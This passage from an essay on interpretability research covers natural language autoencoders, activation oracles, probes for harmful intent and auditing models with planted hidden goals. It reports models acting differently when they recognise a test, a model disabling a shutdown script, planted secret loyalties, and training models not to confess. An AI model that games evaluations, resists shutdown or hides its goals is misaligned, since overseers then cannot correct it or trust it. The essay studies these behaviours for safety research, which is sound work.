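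One way to talk about such concepts is to give them new names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so understanding a machine is partly a problem of communication. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, but consider this impractical. English would be much less useful without the word "house", because people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one and could not form words such as "courthouse".

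A new word may also keep people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as a human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would use a separate word for the model's version, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. People still have to learn what the new word means.

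They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For each of many instructions, Gemma wrote several answers and scored them. Training then adjusted the new word so that asking for a "good" answer, in the new word's sense, made Gemma favour the answers it had scored highest over those it had scored lowest.

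When the researchers used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" answers, although training had never paired the word with "not". The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest. A person can learn that Gemma tends to score refusals low by reading the answers the word produces, but the word itself doesn't show this.

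In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make a newer version of Gemma give single-sentence answers, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary English, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to these models but not to people.

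One way to test a model's description of a new word is to put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measure whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Across seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions closed 83%, and its best single synonyms 39%. This is good evidence that the model can often describe what a word does to it. But "lack" passes the same test, so a description that works on a machine may still mislead a person.

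### Descriptions that a machine writes and reads

This matters because language models now write many of the descriptions in interpretability research, and other models often evaluate them. Machine-written labels for units, such as those for Paulo and Belrose's dictionary entries, are at least tested on other texts, where false labels tend to do badly.

Newer methods describe the activations at a single point. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) studies four oracles and reports problems with using an oracle's stated confidence to judge whether its answer is right. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list vague and invented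 answers among the method's main problems. They also point out that an oracle is hard to evaluate if it can recover the input text from the activations, because it could then answer from the text alone.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave the describing model only the input text. On some tasks it did as well as when it had the activations. Success on those tasks therefore does not show that a description reports anything about the model under study.

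Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the sparse autoencoder's list of active entries with English. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, the two train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

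FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (variance of h)

Here ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. If the variance is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.2, the score is 0.75. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, but objects that the score only compares vectors and doesn't check whether any claim is true. The intended reader is the reconstructor, which can use any wording that helps it rebuild the activation.

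### Three wrong names for one singer

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured separately how useful the descriptions are and how many of their claims the source text supports. For usefulness, a language model read only the description and answered questions about the source, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. For support, a model that could see the source split each description into single claims and checked them. These are the results for four autoencoders that Anthropic released:

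| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text reveals someone's real name, and knowing this probably helps the reconstructor too. Training rewards the whole description, including the invented names.

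When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three open models, the descriptions gained unsupported claims and writing defects as reconstruction improved, but they also gained useful information. The researchers compared each description with one of a similar text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". As reconstruction improved, the right description increasingly outperformed the wrong one at indicating the answer. The descriptions therefore carry specific information about the activations, although a reader cannot trust any one sentence in them.

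The reward also gives no credit for some true statements. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero and its average squared error does not change. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, where ruling out "up" does help. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, though it still does not directly reward agreement with the source.

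Other results confirm that the score is a poor guide to truth. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, autoencoders that began with plausible descriptions became less plausible during training, falling from 21% to 7.6%, while those that began with implausible descriptions improved only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Lek and colleagues note that both groups reached similar reconstruction accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens and quotes an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, without a description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for that version. The researchers do not think this is a major problem yet, because their other evaluations did not suffer.

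A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, because a model can represent something the text never mentions, such as a guess about what comes next. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls descriptions plausible or implausible, never true or false. To test whether a claim is true, researchers would have to intervene on what it describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

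### Whether a helpful account has to be true

These descriptions illustrate a general objection to making explanation relative to an audience. If the best explanation is the one that suits its reader, a false explanation that satisfies the reader might be the best one. The usual reply is that an audience selects among true descriptions and cannot make a false one true. This reply does not assume that the network contains a single correct explanation, so both the pragmatic and explanatory views can use it. It does assume that the reader can understand at least one true description. For AlphaZero's concepts, no short one was available, and Schut and colleagues had to choose between a rough phrase and teaching by example.

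We can test the objection and the reply on a loan application from *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026). A 22-year-old woman who rents her home wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car, and a model rates her a good credit risk. SHAP, a standard method, divides the prediction among the inputs. The loan amount contributes +0.13, towards bad risk. Her age contributes −0.12, renting −0.04, and the car and her sex −0.03 each, all towards good risk. The total is −0.09.

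Cedro and Martens present this result as bare numbers, as a list in sentences and as a short narrative, which they think people understand best. In their narrative, the model starts with the amount and then weighs the applicant's age against it. But SHAP contributions can be added in any order, so they are no evidence of such a sequence. The narrative form made the account easier to follow but also added an unsupported claim, as the objection predicts. Measures of text quality would not detect this. Cedro and Martens found that empty, circular text can match or beat real explanations on standard measures, and the measures they propose instead assess how much a text reads like a narrative.

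However, the account does not need the invented sequence. We could write that the amount counted against the applicant, that her age almost cancelled it out, and that three smaller factors tipped the balance in her favour. This version is just as easy to follow and fully agrees with the numbers. So the reply holds in this case, provided someone checks each sentence against the evidence.

An explanation can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. A shorter version might omit the applicant's sex, which is tied for the smallest contribution. Suppose the model turned down a man whose other details were the same. If his explanation left out sex, he would not know that it had counted in the decision, and he could not contest the decision on that ground. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that lets people contest a decision, so for him the omission would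 be a serious fault, even though a researcher who wanted only the main factors might not mind it.

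## What the explanation is for

The purpose of an explanation determines how precise it must be and what it can leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to make crude changes to a model can use a rougher explanation than someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

### Interpreting at a given precision

*Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) turns this into a maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Vaintrob starts with two extremes, using loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. At one extreme, a simple table of which tokens tend to follow each short run of tokens accounts for almost all of the fall in loss between an untrained transformer and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters, but nobody would say that the table explains Llama. At the other, an exact account would have to include every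 accident of the training run.

Choosing a point in between is harder. Large networks can use spare capacity to memorise single training examples. Each memorised example lowers the loss a little, so an explanation of everything that lowers the loss would have to cover them all. Researchers could ignore whatever doesn't help on new text, but the explanation would still include, say, a circuit for one quotation that fans of an obscure novel have shared a few dozen times. Vaintrob thinks an explanation should leave such circuits out, and that researchers should state the level of loss at which they are explaining the network.

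The percentage of the loss that an explanation accounts for can mislead. Suppose an untrained model has a loss of 10, the trained model has 2 and the table has 3. The table accounts for 7 of the 8 points by which training reduced the loss, or 87.5%. But if a tiny transformer has a loss of 2.8, the table explains none of the large model's improvement over the tiny one. Vaintrob therefore suggests stating an explanation's precision by comparison with a weaker model. For example, an explanation of a new model might be as good as a model from several generations earlier.

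Vaintrob also proposes a way to weaken a network on purpose. An algorithm starts from the trained weights and randomly samples nearby weights that give a chosen, higher loss. This should remove circuits that take a lot of information to specify and improve the loss only slightly, such as most of those that memorise examples. Researchers can then check whether a finding still holds in the weakened network. He acknowledges that loss may not be the best measure of precision.

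Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the maxim to cover this choice, and credit the researcher Nora Belrose with the idea. On their version, one interprets a network only at a given precision and under a given metric for precision. Suppose two accounts predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, with these invented rates of success:

| Account | Plainly worded requests | Disguised requests | All requests, if 1 in 100 is disguised |
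|---|---|---|---|
| One direction in activation space | 99% | 50% | about 98.5% |
| Several interacting features | 95% | 90% | about 95% |

Someone who wants the model to refuse more often would probably choose the first account, because it is better on average and identifies one direction to strengthen. Someone who has to guarantee that the model refuses would care more about the disguised requests, because attackers will choose those. The second account is better on those requests, though 90% is still far from a guarantee. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues argue that finding the group of dimensions that carries a concept may be enough to steer a model, but editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual variable.

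### A goal, a stand-in task and the simplest method

Researchers can spend years making an explanation more precise than its purpose requires. Nanda's team came to think that it had done something like this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team now works. It first picks a goal, called a North Star, that would help make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.

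The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Existing tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction that one can add to a model's activations or subtract from them. When they subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of how the model recognises a test was very incomplete, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

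Another example needed no access to the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it could not tell whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When Nanda's team stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. This was enough to tell the team whether the behaviour was hostile or had a harmless explanation. It would not be enough for an engineer who had to rule out resistance under every possible instruction.

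A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make its researchers believe they had got closer to the goal. That test depends on the researchers' judgement, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

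### A detector for harmful requests

The team reached this position partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it had measured progress mainly by how well an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active entries, but it could not say how useful an improvement in that score was. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

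The researchers trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Others contained a harmful text inside a harmless request, such as asking how many words it has. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless requests. The researchers expected an autoencoder to help most on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that could use only a few meaningful entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

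The result was the opposite. The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the raw activations. Its score was the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar new ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder entry could not fit the training set. A probe using about 20 entries was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

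Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt. These scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information that matters for the task. The cause is unclear. The dictionary may lack the right entries, or harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of entries would capture. They also became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform better.

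The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. An entry that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format, which probably improved the linear probe too. They think they could have found the problem by simpler means, as another team had.

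This experiment was one reason the team deprioritised autoencoders. Other groups had also reported negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat baselines, even in difficult conditions, and that better reconstruction may not lead to better results on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but they kept them as a tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

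The evidence since then is mixed. As of December 2025, Google DeepMind still rated autoencoders highly for discovery but preferred a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for. The title of a May 2026 paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes part of the earlier negative results. A critical survey from October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, considers whether autoencoders recover real features, whether people can interpret them and whether they are useful. These are separate questions, and the experiment on harmful intent bears mainly on usefulness.

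### Full understanding as an aim

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He still wants to understand completely how neural networks work, for two main reasons. The first is that a model's outward behaviour often fits several hypotheses, for example about whether it is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few of its values. Each test gives a little information, some of it misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, may reveal at once that the programmer made several wrong assumptions.

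His second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working at any time, like a program repaired by changing settings until the error went away. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better idea of what would break it. A commenter on Gao's essay adds that pragmatic methods have a built-in limit, because training a model to remove a warning sign that developers' tools detect also rewards it for hiding the sign.

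Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can replace activations with the values that their explanations predict and measure how much the model's performance falls. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and make them stricter as their methods improve. The indirect object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also uses a somewhat stricter test, replacing activations with their averages over general training text instead of over similar sentences. But these circuits come from new models that the team trained to have sparse circuits, so they do not yet explain a model that anyone already uses.

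Another commenter doubts that the aim makes sense, because people cannot hold all the detail of a large model in their heads, and even a complete answer to one question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. If Gao will settle for partial arguments that are more robust, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. This is a good objection to the word "fully", but it doesn't refute Gao's second reason, because partial knowledge of why a method works can also carry over to new models.

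Others object to choosing research by its expected use. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the question of how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before they had them. These examples show that research begun without a use in mind can produce useful theories, but not how often it does. Google DeepMind regards ambitious research as one bet among several and does not ask the researchers to stop, but it wants to judge their work by results on tasks. It also accepts tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

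Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious aim for a different reason. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow individual molecules to predict the weather. They think that if a paragraph could describe the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. A short description also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, and they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers.

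The result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports their practical advice, because a steering vector is a pattern of this kind. Their argument about compression is less convincing as a case against mechanisms in particular, because a description of high-level patterns is short and drops rare cases too. The argument also concerns the whole model, not a single behaviour such as the step through Texas.

### Finding a planted behaviour

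One way to test whether researchers understand a model is to hide something in it. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. The game has a known right answer, which explanations of ordinary models usually lack. Google DeepMind considers it a proxy task for understanding a model, and counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning and needs no access to activations, was also a good baseline in Anthropic's game, so the success is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it first seemed.

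A single model with a single goal can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

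The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each condition, it could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful audits |
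|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target's guesses at the user's next message, with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the target's answer must start with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

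The three best tools do not look inside the model, and without the helper model they did no better than chat. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

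These rates depend on the investigator as well as the tool, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same autoencoder. The behaviours are also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they are planted strongly affects how easy they are to find. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model would be more like one that acquired a hidden goal naturally.

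### Whether success shows that an account is true

AuditBench also shows why failure on a task does not refute an explanation. Some tools produced accurate evidence about a planted behaviour when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but did not help the investigator agent. The agent sometimes used the tools too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it. With summaries from Petri, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The summaries describe what the target model did, so the drop probably came from where they directed the agent's attention.

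A false explanation can also succeed. Suppose Smith and colleagues had labelled the question-mark entry "harmless request" without inspecting their data. A filter based on this wrong label would have done well on the original data but failed on dangerous requests phrased as questions.

Joshi and colleagues raise this problem against a wholly pragmatic approach. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. The filter's success on the original data does not rule out the question-mark explanation. Steering has the same weakness. A vector that makes a model more polite lets researchers control politeness, but it may mix several concepts or act through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

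This applies to the Sonnet 4.5 result as well. Google DeepMind reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without leading it to blackmail anyone, while the vector Anthropic's researchers used did increase misaligned behaviour. All of these vectors were useful for stopping the remarks, but they cannot all have removed the model's awareness of tests and nothing else, because their effects on its behaviour differed. The 8% figure shows that the model can misbehave under this intervention, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave if it really believed that nobody was testing it.

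Nanda's team would accept much of this, since it tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal. Joshi and colleagues add a more specific question, which is what rival explanation a given success has ruled out. For example, in the experiment on harmful intent, some of the unfamiliar prompts asked the model to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters or to find synonyms for its key words. A detector of dangerous words would have classed these harmless requests as harmful, so the linear probe's score of 0.999 is good evidence that it responds to more than vocabulary. The score does not show that the model has a single concept of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the probe may instead combine many concepts, and such a probe could score just as well.
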